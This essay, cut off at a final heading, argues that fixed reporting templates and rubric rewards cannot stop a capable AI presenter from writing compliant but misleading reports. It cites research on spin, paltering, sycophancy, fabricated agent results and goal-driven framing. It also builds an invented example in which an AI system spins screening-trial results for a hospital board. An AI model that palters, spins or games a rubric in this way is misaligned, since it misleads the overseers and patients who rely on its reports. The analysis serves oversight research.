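# Why Fixed Reporting Templates Leave Room for Misleading Reports by Capable AI Systems

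## Reporting templates and the choices they leave

A reporting template is a fixed list of fields, rules or criteria, set in advance, that a report must satisfy. Medical journals apply templates to reports of clinical trials, and AI developers apply them to the output of language models. Both do so for much the same reason. A writer with a stake in the outcome can pick the flattering facts when free to decide what to report, and a template designed by other people removes some of that freedom.

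Every such arrangement has a presenter and an overseer. The presenter is the person or AI system that writes the report and gains from its approval. The overseer is the person, body or model that reads the report and decides whether to approve it. The record is everything the presenter did and observed, and the overseer usually sees the report but little of the record. A report is compliant if it satisfies every requirement of the template as written. It is misleading if it leads its intended reader to a conclusion that the full record does not support, which can happen even when every sentence in it is true. A report can be both compliant and misleading, so it matters how much an overseer learns from compliance when the presenter is a capable AI system.

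### The abuses behind the templates

A reporting checklist lists what a finished report must contain. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials, the experiments in which chance decides who gets a treatment. It dates from 1996, and the current version, published in the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items. A longer companion paper, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives the reasoning behind each item, and much of that reasoning concerns how earlier trial reports misled people.

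A report can mislead by leaving out the denominator. "The treatment halved deaths" could describe a fall from 200 deaths in 1,000 patients to 100, or from 2 to 1. The relative reduction is 50% in both cases, but the absolute reduction is 10 percentage points in the first and 0.1 in the second. CONSORT therefore requires the number of participants behind every result and, for yes-or-no outcomes, both the relative and the absolute effect. Hopewell and colleagues note that both clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure.

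Reports can also leave out harms. The 2001 checklist had a single item on them, and *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, a systematic review, attributes a 2004 extension of CONSORT to evidence that trial reports covered harms poorly and out of balance with benefits. The 2025 checklist requires trials to report all harms in each group. The wording of the requirement matters. In a review of trials from 2006 and 2007 that Hopewell and colleagues cite, 89% of 133 reports mentioned adverse events and so would have met a rule that required only a mention. Yet 27% gave no information on severe adverse events, and 48% gave none on patients who withdrew because of adverse events.

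CONSORT also requires trial reports to separate the analyses that researchers planned from those they thought of after seeing the data. Someone who can divide the patients by age, sex or hospital after seeing the results has a good chance of finding a subgroup in which the treatment looks impressive. In one survey of 72 surgical trials, 27 reported a total of 54 subgroup analyses, and 91% of these were unplanned. Only 6% tested statistically whether the subgroups differed from each other.

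Checklists seem to make reports more complete. Hopewell and colleagues describe a review covering 16,604 trials in which 25 of 27 CONSORT items were reported more completely in journals that endorsed the checklist than in journals that did not. They add that this cannot prove endorsement caused the difference, and journals that endorse CONSORT may well be stricter in other ways.

A checklist that governs only the finished report is particularly weak against outcome switching, which is choosing the outcome after seeing the data. If researchers measure ten independent outcomes of a useless treatment and use the usual 5% threshold for significance, they have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result, and they can report that one as if it had been the point of the study all along. The remedy is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a time-stamped plan of the study and its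 analysis before they observe any outcomes, so that readers can compare the report with the plan. In *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox*, Mellor, Corker and Whaley define a preregistration template as a form that helps researchers write such a plan in full. It differs from a checklist like CONSORT mainly in that researchers complete it before the study. It is also meant to discourage them from leaving results unreported, from "p-hacking" (trying analyses until one comes out significant) and from inventing the hypothesis after the results are known.

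A registered report is a journal article whose plan must go through peer review before anyone observes the outcomes. The journal may not withdraw its provisional acceptance because of what the outcomes turn out to be. Both conditions come from the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page, according to which over 300 journals use the format. Like the other devices, a registered report restricts what the presenter may write, but it also changes what the presenter gains, because more attractive results no longer help to secure publication.

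Reporting templates work only if someone enforces them. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* describes how Goldacre and colleagues checked 76 trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals, all of which endorse the CONSORT reporting guidelines. Outcome switching was common, and some of the journals were reluctant to print letters pointing it out. An overseer can catch this kind of rule-breaking by comparing the report with the registration, but a report that follows the rules and still misleads is a harder problem.

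### Rubrics for AI output

Developers of language models have arrived at templates by a different road. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for scoring an AI system's output, and the score often serves as the system's training reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics of 7 to 20 items for each question in medicine and science. In their simplest scheme a second language model, the judge, decides for each criterion $j$ whether the response meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is

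$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of the criterion. With an essential criterion at 1.0, an important one at 0.7 and an optional one at 0.3, a response that meets the first and the last scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. A fact that bears on no criterion does not enter the sum, so a response earns the same whether it includes that fact or leaves it out.

The older method, which trains a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, can be exploited through superficial appeal. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such models tend to score answers on length, formatting quirks and the raters' biases. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that a single opaque score makes it hard to see why an answer did well, whereas a rubric splits the score into parts that a person can read and control.

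Rubrics do improve training. In the best variant in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. Training on this rating beat training on a judge's rating without a rubric by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations scored with physicians' rubrics. A single generic list of criteria used for every question did worse than rubrics written for the particular question. Gunjal and colleagues think this is because the generic criteria missed requirements and common failures specific to each question.

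### Discretion

Any choice a template does not settle is left to the presenter's discretion, and template designers often openly acknowledge leaving some choices open. Hopewell and colleagues describe CONSORT as a minimum set of items. They say authors should address each item somewhere in the article, in enough detail and in the journal's own style, but they suggest no rigid structure. They also warn against using the checklist to assess a trial's quality.

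Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, tried to measure discretion directly. They took 29 choices that a researcher could exploit to get a significant result, such as how to treat outliers or when to stop collecting data, and scored how much each preregistration restricted them. A 0 meant that the plan did not restrict the choice at all, a 2 that it allowed only one reading, and a 3 that it also explicitly ruled out any departure. The sample was 53 preregistrations in a loose format with little guidance and 52 in a structured format with 26 questions and detailed instructions. The median score was 0.57 for the loose format and 0.81 for the structured one, and the highest score for any preregistration was 1.47.

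The strict scoring makes those numbers look worse than they are. Every preregistration got 0 for ruling out a switch to another primary outcome because none said explicitly that there would be no other, though many researchers presumably thought that naming one outcome was enough. Researchers also chose their own format, so the more careful ones may have chosen the structured one. Still, the structured format did best where it had a specific prompt, and low scores were mostly for choices its instructions did not address. A seemingly clear answer could also leave a lot open. For example, "We will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale" does not specify which items count or how to combine them.

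### Pressure towards approval

Discretion matters more the harder the presenter looks for ways to use it. Optimization pressure is any process, such as training, search or planning, that selects reports that are likely to win approval. Researchers who want to publish are under some optimization pressure, and an AI system can be under a great deal.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Shan and Shao call the dominant way of aligning language models with human preferences, makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rated highly or preferred in comparisons. A user can have a similar effect without training by telling the model to write a report that the board will accept, or to keep revising a draft until a judge model passes it.

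OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to shape its models, and that it focused too much on short-term feedback for one update in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began to withdraw it three days after release. The episode is evidence that training on approval can pull a model away from what its developers wanted. But it involved ordinary conversation without a reporting template, so it doesn't show whether a fixed list of requirements would have prevented the problem.

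### The argument

The case against relying on templates can be put in four steps:

1. Every finite template leaves some reports that are both compliant and misleading.
2. Pressure towards approval selects for those reports.
3. Adding requirements moves the problem without ending it.
4. So compliance by a capable presenter is weak evidence that the report gives an accurate picture.

Step 1 claims that the template is incomplete, which would be fairly harmless alone because a gap misleads nobody if no presenter finds it. Step 2 adds the search for gaps. It also assumes, though this is easy to overlook, that some of the misleading reports the template allows win approval more often than accurate ones do. Where the facts are good enough to win approval unaided, the pressure to win approval has little effect on the report. Step 3 answers the objection that the template can be patched each time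 someone notices a misleading report. The worry is that the presenter then turns to the nearest unblocked strategy, the option most like the forbidden one that the rules still allow.

An overseer can treat compliance with a template as evidence of accuracy only to the extent that accurate reports comply more often than misleading ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of accurate reports comply. If a clumsy presenter gets only 20% of its misleading reports past the template, compliance multiplies the odds that a report is accurate by 0.95/0.20, or nearly five. If a more capable presenter gets 90% past the same template, compliance multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

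Templates can still be useful. Even in the second case, the template may have brought out facts that the overseer would not otherwise have seen, and an overseer who reads them closely can benefit. The argument is against treating compliance itself as the sign that all is well.

### A constructed example

The following case is invented. An AI system reports to a hospital board on a screening tool, a piece of software that flags patients who may have a serious disease. The board will decide from the report whether to adopt the tool, and the system gains if it does. In the trial, staff at four sites screened 1,000 patients in the usual way and 1,000 with the tool. The record contains these results:

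| | Usual screening | With the tool | Relative change | Absolute change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed serious cases, all sites (1,000 patients per arm) | 8 | 6 | −25% | −0.2 |
| False alarms, all sites (1,000 per arm) | 50 | 120 | +140% | +7.0 |
| Missed serious cases, one site (250 per arm) | 4 | 1 | −75% | −1.2 |
| Missed serious cases, other three sites together (750 per arm) | 4 | 5 | +25% | +0.13 |

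A template modelled on CONSORT would require the report to include the patient numbers and the absolute changes, as well as the false alarms if the template's designers count them as harms. The system could still choose which figure to put first in the summary.

The tool produced 70 more false alarms and 2 fewer missed cases, or 35 extra false alarms for each missed case avoided. The rise in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance, but the fall in missed cases could be. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 2.15 for the ratio of the missed-case rates with and without the tool, so the data are consistent with a tool that prevents nearly three quarters of misses or one that doubles them. The improvement comes entirely from one site, and missed cases rose slightly at the other three combined. A board that read the whole record would conclude that the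 tool substantially increases false alarms and that nobody yet knows whether it catches more disease.

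## Reports that comply with a template and still mislead

In the screening example, the AI system could send the hospital board two sentences: "Missed serious cases fell by 25% with the tool, from 8 to 6 per 1,000 patients, a drop of 0.2 percentage points. False alarms, the usual price of vigilance, rose from 50 to 120 per 1,000." Every figure is correct, and the sentences include the patient numbers, absolute changes and harms that a template modelled on CONSORT would require. But a board that relies on them will probably conclude that the tool catches more disease with a tolerable increase in false alarms, and the record does not support that conclusion.

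Let $S(R)$ be the set of conclusions that the record $R$ supports, and let $c(r)$ be the conclusion that the intended reader, reading with ordinary care, draws from the report $r$. The report is misleading if $c(r)$ is not in $S(R)$, even if $c(r)$ is true. If later trials show that the tool does catch more disease, the report will still have misled the board, because the record did not support that conclusion.

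### Four ways a report can fail

A report complies with a template only if its entries are true. If the template requires the number of missed cases, the report must give the actual number. A compliant but misleading report is therefore different from three other failures, which need different remedies.

| Failure | Example from the screening trial | Satisfies the template? | Misleads the board? | How an overseer could catch it |
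|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entry | "Missed cases fell from 8 to 3" | No | Yes | Compare the entry with the record |
| Undisclosed departure | The plan promised results from all four sites, and the report silently covers one | No | Usually | Compare the report with the plan |
| Compliant but uninformative | Under "Limitations": "As in any trial, some results may not generalise" | Yes | No | Read it |
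| Compliant and misleading | The two sentences to the board | Yes | Yes | Compare the board's conclusion with the record |

False entries are common in research that AI agents write up. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which about 80% of the cases inspected had fabricated or invalidated results. It also cites two case studies from 2026 that point to selective reporting rather than invention. Adding fields to a template can't prevent false entries, because a presenter willing to invent one number can also invent numbers for the new fields.

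The best evidence on departures from preregistered plans comes from studies of the brain's electrical activity. In *A registered report of preregistration practices*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues compared published papers with their plans. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, they found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, of which 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92 (16%) fully followed their plans. On average, the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered across eight criteria, including the hypothesis, sample size, rules for excluding data and statistical method.

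That is a poor result for preregistration, but the failure was in enforcement, not completeness. The plans already contained the requirements that the papers did not meet, so a reviewer with both documents could have found the mismatches. A longer template would have given the researchers more requirements to miss. Clayson attributes the lapses to lack of time, not fraud. It also matters whether researchers disclose their deviations. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined 27 preregistered studies, all from articles published with a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science*. Two had no deviations from the plan, one disclosed all of its deviations, and nine disclosed none of theirs.

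A plan can be enforced only where it is specific, though, because a vague plan allows choices that would count as departures from a specific one.

An uninformative report wastes the overseer's time but leaves their beliefs roughly unchanged. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models' indifference to truth, describes two relevant habits, empty rhetoric (fluent text without substance) and weasel words (such as "may help improve results in some cases"). An overseer who notices that a field contains nothing can ask again. The report begins to mislead when the overseer is reassured because they take the completed field as a sign that someone looked into the matter.

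### How a compliant report misleads

The two sentences to the board mislead through choices made within the template's fields. The relative change comes before the absolute one, the benefit comes before the harm, and the phrase "the usual price of vigilance" presents 70 extra false alarms as normal. Medical researchers use the term "spin" for presenting results so that a treatment looks better than the evidence warrants. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two abstracts for the same breast-cancer trial. Both give the same main result, a hazard ratio of 0.92 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14, which means that the disease progressed at a slightly lower rate with treatment A than with the comparator, but the difference was not statistically significant. The original abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator,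 while the neutral rewrite concludes that it "was not more effective".

Spin is widespread. Manual audits summarised in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) found it in 47–71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. Yuan and Tan examined 423 medical AI studies from 2023 in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*. In 56% of the studies, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on significant results, and 71% used strong statements such as "clearly shows" in the body of the paper. Another 24% figure covers studies that recommended clinical use without validating the tool on outside data in the same study. An older review of 62 machine-learning studies in cancer prognosis, *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, found overly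 strong or leading words in 56%.

Some spin breaks the rules, as when authors leave out a disappointing main outcome that most templates require them to report. But spin also includes wrong conclusions drawn from correctly reported data, which a template that governs only the data does not prevent. Registering trials in advance does not seem to solve the problem either. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* covers acupuncture trials whose main outcome was not significant. The abstract's conclusion contained spin in 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance (48%) and 17 of the 26 unregistered ones (65%), a gap that could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

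A presenter can also determine much of a report before filling in any fields, by choosing what to measure, what to compare it with and when to stop. Suppose that halfway through the screening trial, with 500 patients in each arm, 5 cases had been missed without the tool and 2 with it. A system free to stop there could truthfully report a 60% fall, although the full trial ended with 8 missed cases without the tool and 6 with it, a 25% fall. Repeated checks of the data also make false positives more likely. A researcher who tests a useless treatment after each fifth of the patients, and stops at the first result below the 5% significance threshold, has about a 14% chance of announcing a success.

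A report can comply with its template and still mislead through its choice of comparison. Suppose an AI system evaluates a medical screening tool that raises the alarm much more often than usual screening does. Staff who simply lowered their own threshold for referring patients would also catch more cases and raise more false alarms, so the informative comparison is between the tool and usual screening at the same rate of false alarms. If the system never runs that comparison, it can honestly fill in the "comparator" field with the weaker one, against usual screening at its current threshold. An overseer who checks the report against the record will find no discrepancy, because the better comparison is missing from both.

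Even routine work involves many such choices. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity* reviews 202 studies of a single brain response, the one that follows a mistake. Only two of the studies, which shared a project, processed and measured their recordings in the same way throughout. For the core cleaning steps alone, the studies used 163 different combinations. Most of these researchers were presumably not looking for a flattering result, but someone who was could have tried many different analyses.

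A template can also be too coarse to distinguish records that call for different decisions. Suppose two hospitals have identical totals, including 120 false alarms, but a repeat blood test settles each false alarm by the next morning in the first hospital, while each one leads to a biopsy in the second. A board could reasonably adopt the tool in the first hospital and reject it in the second, yet a field for the number of false alarms would contain "120" in both reports.

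Even a completely scripted report, which leaves the presenter no discretion, would have this defect. A board that realises "120" fits both cases can withhold judgement. But if the worse case is true, the report misleads a board that assumes the milder one, and the presenter has an incentive not to correct it. A counting argument suggests that, once records are varied enough, every finite template produces the same report for some pairs of different records.

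### What the reader infers

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. In its example, a seller's sales have grown for ten years, but the seller expects them to be flat next year. Asked about next year, the seller could lie by predicting growth, or palter by replying that sales have grown consistently for the past ten years. Paltering also differs from lying by omission, in which the seller just lets the other person's mistaken belief stand.

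People seem to prefer paltering (misleading with true statements) to lying, even when it gives them a lower chance of a bonus. In one experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and had to answer a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Among those who could either tell the truth or flatly deny any problems, 55% chose the denial. Among those who could either tell the truth or truthfully remark on how well the car had started in the cold the week before, 71% chose the remark, although it gave a 60% chance of a bonus, compared with 80% for the denial. Participants also rated the remark as more ethical than the denial. A rule that every statement must be true therefore forbids the kind of deception that people are already more reluctant to use.

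In a survey by the same researchers, 52% of 184 executives reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% reported outright lies. The survey deserves less weight than the experiment because Francesca Gino, whose data in other papers came under investigation, helped collect the survey data. This is according to three of her co-authors on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, who also state that she did not collect the data for the experiments.

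Rogers and colleagues found that when a palter is discovered, the person who paltered stresses that they told the truth, while the other person feels misled and says so. Both can be right, because the first claim is about the text and the second is about what a reader concluded from it. Inspecting the text alone can't settle whether the reader was misled.

The same table can inform one reader and mislead another. If the template also requires a confidence interval, the system might report 0.26 to 2.15 for the ratio of missed-case rates. A statistician would see that the interval includes 1 and conclude that the trial has not settled whether the tool catches more disease. A lay board member who has never come across a confidence interval would read past it and remember the 25%. The definition covers this case by referring to the intended reader, but the template's designer must still decide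 who that reader is and find out what such a reader would conclude.

Expertise only partly protects readers from spin. In 2014 Boutron and colleagues showed clinicians and cancer researchers abstracts, with and without spin, of trials whose main outcomes were not statistically significant. The experts rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when the abstract contained spin, even though they also rated those trials as less rigorous. Some of the spun abstracts also left out results, so favourable wording alone does not explain the effect.

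Using a language model as the overseer does not obviously help. Yun and colleagues gave the same 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 language models from 2024 and earlier, and spin raised every model's rating of the benefit by more than it had raised the experts'. Some of these models identified spin with over 80% accuracy when asked to look for it, so being able to recognise a misleading report evidently does not ensure that a model will discount it. Newer models may well do better.

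Reports that mislead unintentionally are another hard case. Paltering, as Rogers and colleagues use the term, requires a speaker who knows what false conclusion the listener will draw, but a report can mislead without that knowledge. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, a guide for dental researchers, acknowledges that spin can be unintentional, and AI systems can produce something similar. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave AI agents identical numbers under different descriptions, in medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. The agents more readily reached an affirmative conclusion when the description concerned something they already rated as likely, and some also chose different analyses. Neither the task nor the record of the decision revealed those prior beliefs.

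A screening system that assumes such tools work could therefore write the two sentences to the board in good faith. The board makes the same mistake whether or not the system meant to mislead it. Intent does matter for assigning blame, and perhaps for choosing a remedy, since an appeal to honesty has little effect on a presenter who is already sincere.

### The same six facts under two instructions

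*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) is the most direct test of choices about how to fill in a template's fields. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios, 20 in each of eight domains such as finance, healthcare, law and the workplace. In each scenario, a person or group faces a decision and an institution wants a particular outcome. Each also includes six facts, three that favour that outcome and three that weigh against it. A language model drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them.

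Each model wrote two summaries per scenario from the same facts in the same order. Under the neutral prompt, it was told to write a concise summary to support the decision, using only the facts provided. Under the goal-conditioned prompt, it was given a role and told what the institution wanted the summary to achieve. For example, it might be an enrolment specialist for a health plan that wanted to increase enrolment. No prompt included an instruction to deceive. The 12 configurations came from the GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, and some models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

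Giannouris and colleagues then computed five scores for each summary and subtracted the neutral result from the goal-conditioned one. For selection, with $I^+$ and $I^-$ as the sets of favourable and adverse facts that appear in the summary, the score is

$$\psi_{\text{sel}} = \frac{|I^+|}{3} - \frac{|I^-|}{3}$$

so dropping one adverse fact raises it by a third. For emphasis, with $T^+$ and $T^-$ as the amounts of text devoted to each side, it is $(T^+ - T^-)/(T^+ + T^-)$. For framing, a judge model marks each stated fact as worded in favour of the institution's goal (1), neutrally (0) or against it (−1), and the score is the average.

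| Measure | What a positive shift means | Lowest and highest shift among the 12 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Coverage tilts towards favourable facts | −0.004 to 0.031 |
| Emphasis | Favourable facts get a larger share of the text | −0.028 to 0.146 |
| Ordering | Favourable facts come before adverse ones more often | 0.035 to 0.171 |
| Specificity | The summary loses more of the original numbers | −0.005 to 0.039 |
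| Framing | The wording favours the goal more | 0.146 to 0.305 |

Selection hardly changed, with even the largest shift amounting to about one fact in every eleven summaries. Framing shifted significantly in all 12 configurations, by 0.20 on average, equivalent to moving 20 of every 100 stated facts from neutral to favourable wording. Ordering shifted significantly in 11 configurations and emphasis in 7. The effect was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero for most models in law, perhaps because legal writing is more cautious. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced it.

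In one scenario, a family is choosing a health plan. The neutral summary lists the annual limit on what the family might pay as $8,900, and the goal-conditioned summary lists it as "just $8,900". The second summary also describes the plan's refusal to cover care outside its network, except in listed emergencies, as an "emergency safety net". It adds the claim that this restriction keeps premiums low, which is not among the six facts. A simple rule against unsupported statements would let an overseer object to the claim about premiums, but not to "just" or "safety net".

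Most of these summaries would have satisfied a template that required every material fact. All six facts appeared in 93% of the goal-conditioned summaries and 97% of the neutral ones, so knowing that a summary was complete would barely help a reader tell which prompt produced it. It would multiply the odds of the neutral prompt by only about 1.04. Giannouris and colleagues still found a significant shift in ordering in 11 of the 12 configurations when they kept only the pairs in which both summaries contained all six facts.

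The size of the framing effect is less certain than its direction. A small model, Qwen3-8B, did the scoring, and it agreed exactly with a manual check on 79 of 100 framing judgements. When a larger Llama model rescored two models' outputs, the average shift rose from 0.19 to 0.29 for one and from 0.23 to 0.32 for the other. The near-absence of selective omission may not carry over to real reports, because the facts are synthetic and already sorted into six short statements, whereas a real record is long and leaves more room for omission. Eight of the 12 configurations used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems. In a follow-up with two models, an instruction not to soften or amplify any fact cut the framing shift by more than 60%.

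The study also provides little evidence about what readers would believe. Two annotators compared the summaries in 50 pairs, half with the highest distortion scores and half with the lowest. They picked the goal-conditioned summary as giving a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgements of high-scoring pairs and 14% of their judgements of low-scoring pairs. But the annotators could see all six facts, and Giannouris and colleagues did not measure the beliefs or decisions of an overseer who has only the summary.

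Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how conversations, rather than reports, changed beliefs. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue that the theory was true. Fact-checks classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a further experiment, half of the 818 participants talked to a model arguing for the theory. This time the instructions also required accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims fell from 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief fell to 4.6 points.

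The accuracy rule, a single sentence of instruction, thus removed more than half of the effect. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, and sometimes argued against it once it began to set out accurate facts. Where it did argue for the theory, 64% of the original effect remained. The few remaining false claims cannot easily explain this remaining effect, since belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

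## Is every finite template incomplete?

The counting argument for this premise starts from the fact that there are far more possible records than possible reports. A template with 20 yes-or-no fields allows $2^{20}$ different reports, about a million. Even if the record of the screening trial held only one yes-or-no result for each of its 2,000 patients, there would be $2^{2000}$ possible records, a number with 603 digits. Many different records must therefore produce the same report. This is harmless if the same decision is right for all the records that share a report, because the report then omits only details that do not affect the decision.

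### What it takes for a template to fail

Suppose that a template leaves no discretion, so that each record $R$ leads to exactly one report $f(R)$ out of a finite number. Let $v(R)$ be the correct verdict on that record, such as "adopt", "reject" or "run a larger trial". The template is incomplete if there are two records $R_1$ and $R_2$ for which

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad \text{but} \quad v(R_1) \neq v(R_2)$$

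A board that sees only the shared report cannot reach the right verdict in both cases, as with the two hospitals that both reported 120 false alarms.

Most templates leave discretion, so each record has several compliant reports. Bertomeu, in *Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale*, uses a similar set-up for sellers who know more than their buyers, where each type of seller has a set of reports it can truthfully make. A template shrinks that set, but it still fails if two records with different correct verdicts share a compliant report. A template that leaves discretion therefore fails much more easily than one that leaves none. For example, if the AI system may choose which hospital site to describe, it can write the same page about a tool that worked at all four sites and a tool that worked at only one.

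Completeness in this sense is only a minimum, because it concerns the information in a report and not how people read it.

### Templates with no gap

Some very short templates are complete. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the sealed logger in a vaccine fridge read above 8°C at any time in 30 days. At one reading a minute, the record has 43,200 readings, but the template needs only one field, for the highest. A huge number of different records would share the entry "7.1°C", and the correct verdict for all of them is "no". A template with a single verified "yes" or "no" would also be complete, because that field would equal $v$.

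Exhaustive checking also works if the domain is closed. For example, a dose calculator that accepts four drugs and whole-number body weights from 1 to 150 kg has 600 possible inputs. A pharmacist can check them all against a reference table and report the number of wrong doses. A count of zero rules out wrong doses unless someone adds a fifth drug or enters a weight in pounds.

Real verdicts have reasons behind them. The verdict on the fridge depends on one feature of the record, so a template can discard everything else. The counting argument would succeed if verdicts were instead random, like coin tosses. A report shared by 100 records would then be safe only if all 100 tosses came out the same, which has a probability of $2^{-99}$.

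Both examples also depend on an overseer who can check the entry. The wording of a field headed "Is the tool worth adopting?" matches the verdict, but if the overseer can't check the answer, the presenter will write "yes" for good and bad tools alike.

An overseer could try to make any template complete by adopting a decision rule that uses only the information in it. The hospital board might resolve to adopt the tool if and only if missed cases fall by at least a fifth and false alarms less than triple. Four checkable counts would then settle the decision, and the tool in the trial would pass, with a 25% fall in missed cases and 2.4 times as many false alarms. But the board presumably cares about patients, and the rule would approve a tool whose benefit could easily be due to chance. So although the template would contain everything needed to apply the rule, following the rule could still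 fail to serve the board's aims.

### Publishing the whole record

The simplest complete template might be "attach everything". No two records then share a report, so the formal failure can't occur. The instruction is only two words long, but it allows an unlimited number of reports. The claim that every finite template is incomplete is therefore false unless "finite" means that the template allows only finitely many reports.

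If a report attaches the full record, the reader's time becomes the limit. Suppose an AI agent's log of a project runs to 10 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 667 hours to read it, or nearly 17 working weeks. A board with one afternoon will read a small part and take away a few points. If $g$ maps a report to what the board takes away from it, the board's decision depends on $g(f(R))$. Like a template, $g$ has only finitely many outcomes, and two records can differ on a page nobody opened yet leave the board with the same points. The presenter may also influence which pages people open by choosing the order or number of files.

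Jiang and Yang take a similar approach in a draft paper on accounting rules. In their model, an entrepreneur sells shares to investors and can commit in advance to a set of disclosure rules. Perfect disclosure would be best, but it would require conveying an infinite amount of information, which they say is usually unrealistic. They therefore look for the best set of rules that conveys a finite amount.

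A language model can read the 10 million words much faster than a person. This loosens the limit considerably and may be the best reason to publish full records even when no human will read them. But faster reading doesn't help with a comparison the presenter never ran.

### Premises that rescue the claim

The claim that templates are incomplete needs three premises beyond the counting argument:

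- The domain is rich. For any list of fields short enough to use, there are records that agree on every field and differ in many other ways.
- No checkable field, and no short combination of checkable fields, coincides with the verdict.
- The reader is bounded and can't take in the whole record.

Because the reader is bounded, any template has a short list of fields. Richness means that some records agree on all those fields but differ elsewhere. If these differences never changed the verdict, the fields would determine it, which the premise about checkable fields rules out. So at least two records produce the same report but have different verdicts $v$.

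The derivation is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the premise about checkable fields, which comes close to restating the conclusion. That premise can't be established by counting and needs an argument about the particular domain. Failing to think of a good field is weak evidence that none exists. For example, before anyone builds a sealed temperature logger, it may seem that no short report could capture a fridge's temperature history.

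The strongest version of the claim, that every finite template is incomplete, is false, as the fridge and the calculator show. A weaker version, that many templates now in use are incomplete, is almost certainly true, given how much discretion Bakker and colleagues found in preregistrations. But the weaker version isn't enough to support the argument against relying on templates alone, because a defender can reply that better templates will close the gaps.

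The moderate version is that every usable template is incomplete in a rich domain where no short set of checkable facts settles the verdict. This version holds, but only for domains that meet that condition. The hospital board's decision probably does, since it depends on what happens to patients after a false alarm, how much the sites differ, what staff would have done without the tool, and other factors that a new hospital could add. A test of whether a program returns the right answer on a fixed set of inputs probably doesn't. Many tasks for AI systems combine both kinds of question, so a template might be complete for one part of a report and incomplete for the rest.

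Even the moderate version is only a claim that a gap exists, perhaps for one pair of records in a trillion. The theorems in the next step of the argument are stronger, because they concern how bad the outcome can get when a system optimizes only part of what people value.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation that could matter. The parties can't foresee every situation, and writing down the ones they do foresee takes time. Some facts, such as whether a supplier really tried, are clear to both parties but impossible to prove in court. Reporting templates face similar obstacles when the domain is rich, the reader can take in only so much, and no checkable field captures the verdict.

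Some economists accept that contracts have gaps and ask who should decide what a contract leaves open. Similarly, an overseer using a reporting template can keep the right to ask further questions and to reject a report that complies with it. An overseer who promises to approve any report that satisfies the template gives up that right.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, applied this theory to AI in 2018. They compare the objective that a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract. They argue that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. For example, a baker who orders flour doesn't need a clause saying that it must be fit to eat. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can also use law and culture to fill gaps in their objectives.

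Applied to templates, this would mean that the presenter reads "report the harms" as "make sure the board understands the harms". That would help a great deal if the presenter wants to comply in spirit. But the presenter also needs a reason to honour an implied term. People honour such terms partly because courts and customers can punish them if they don't. A presenter that gains only from approval could understand the term perfectly and still exploit the gap in the template.

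### The sceptical reader

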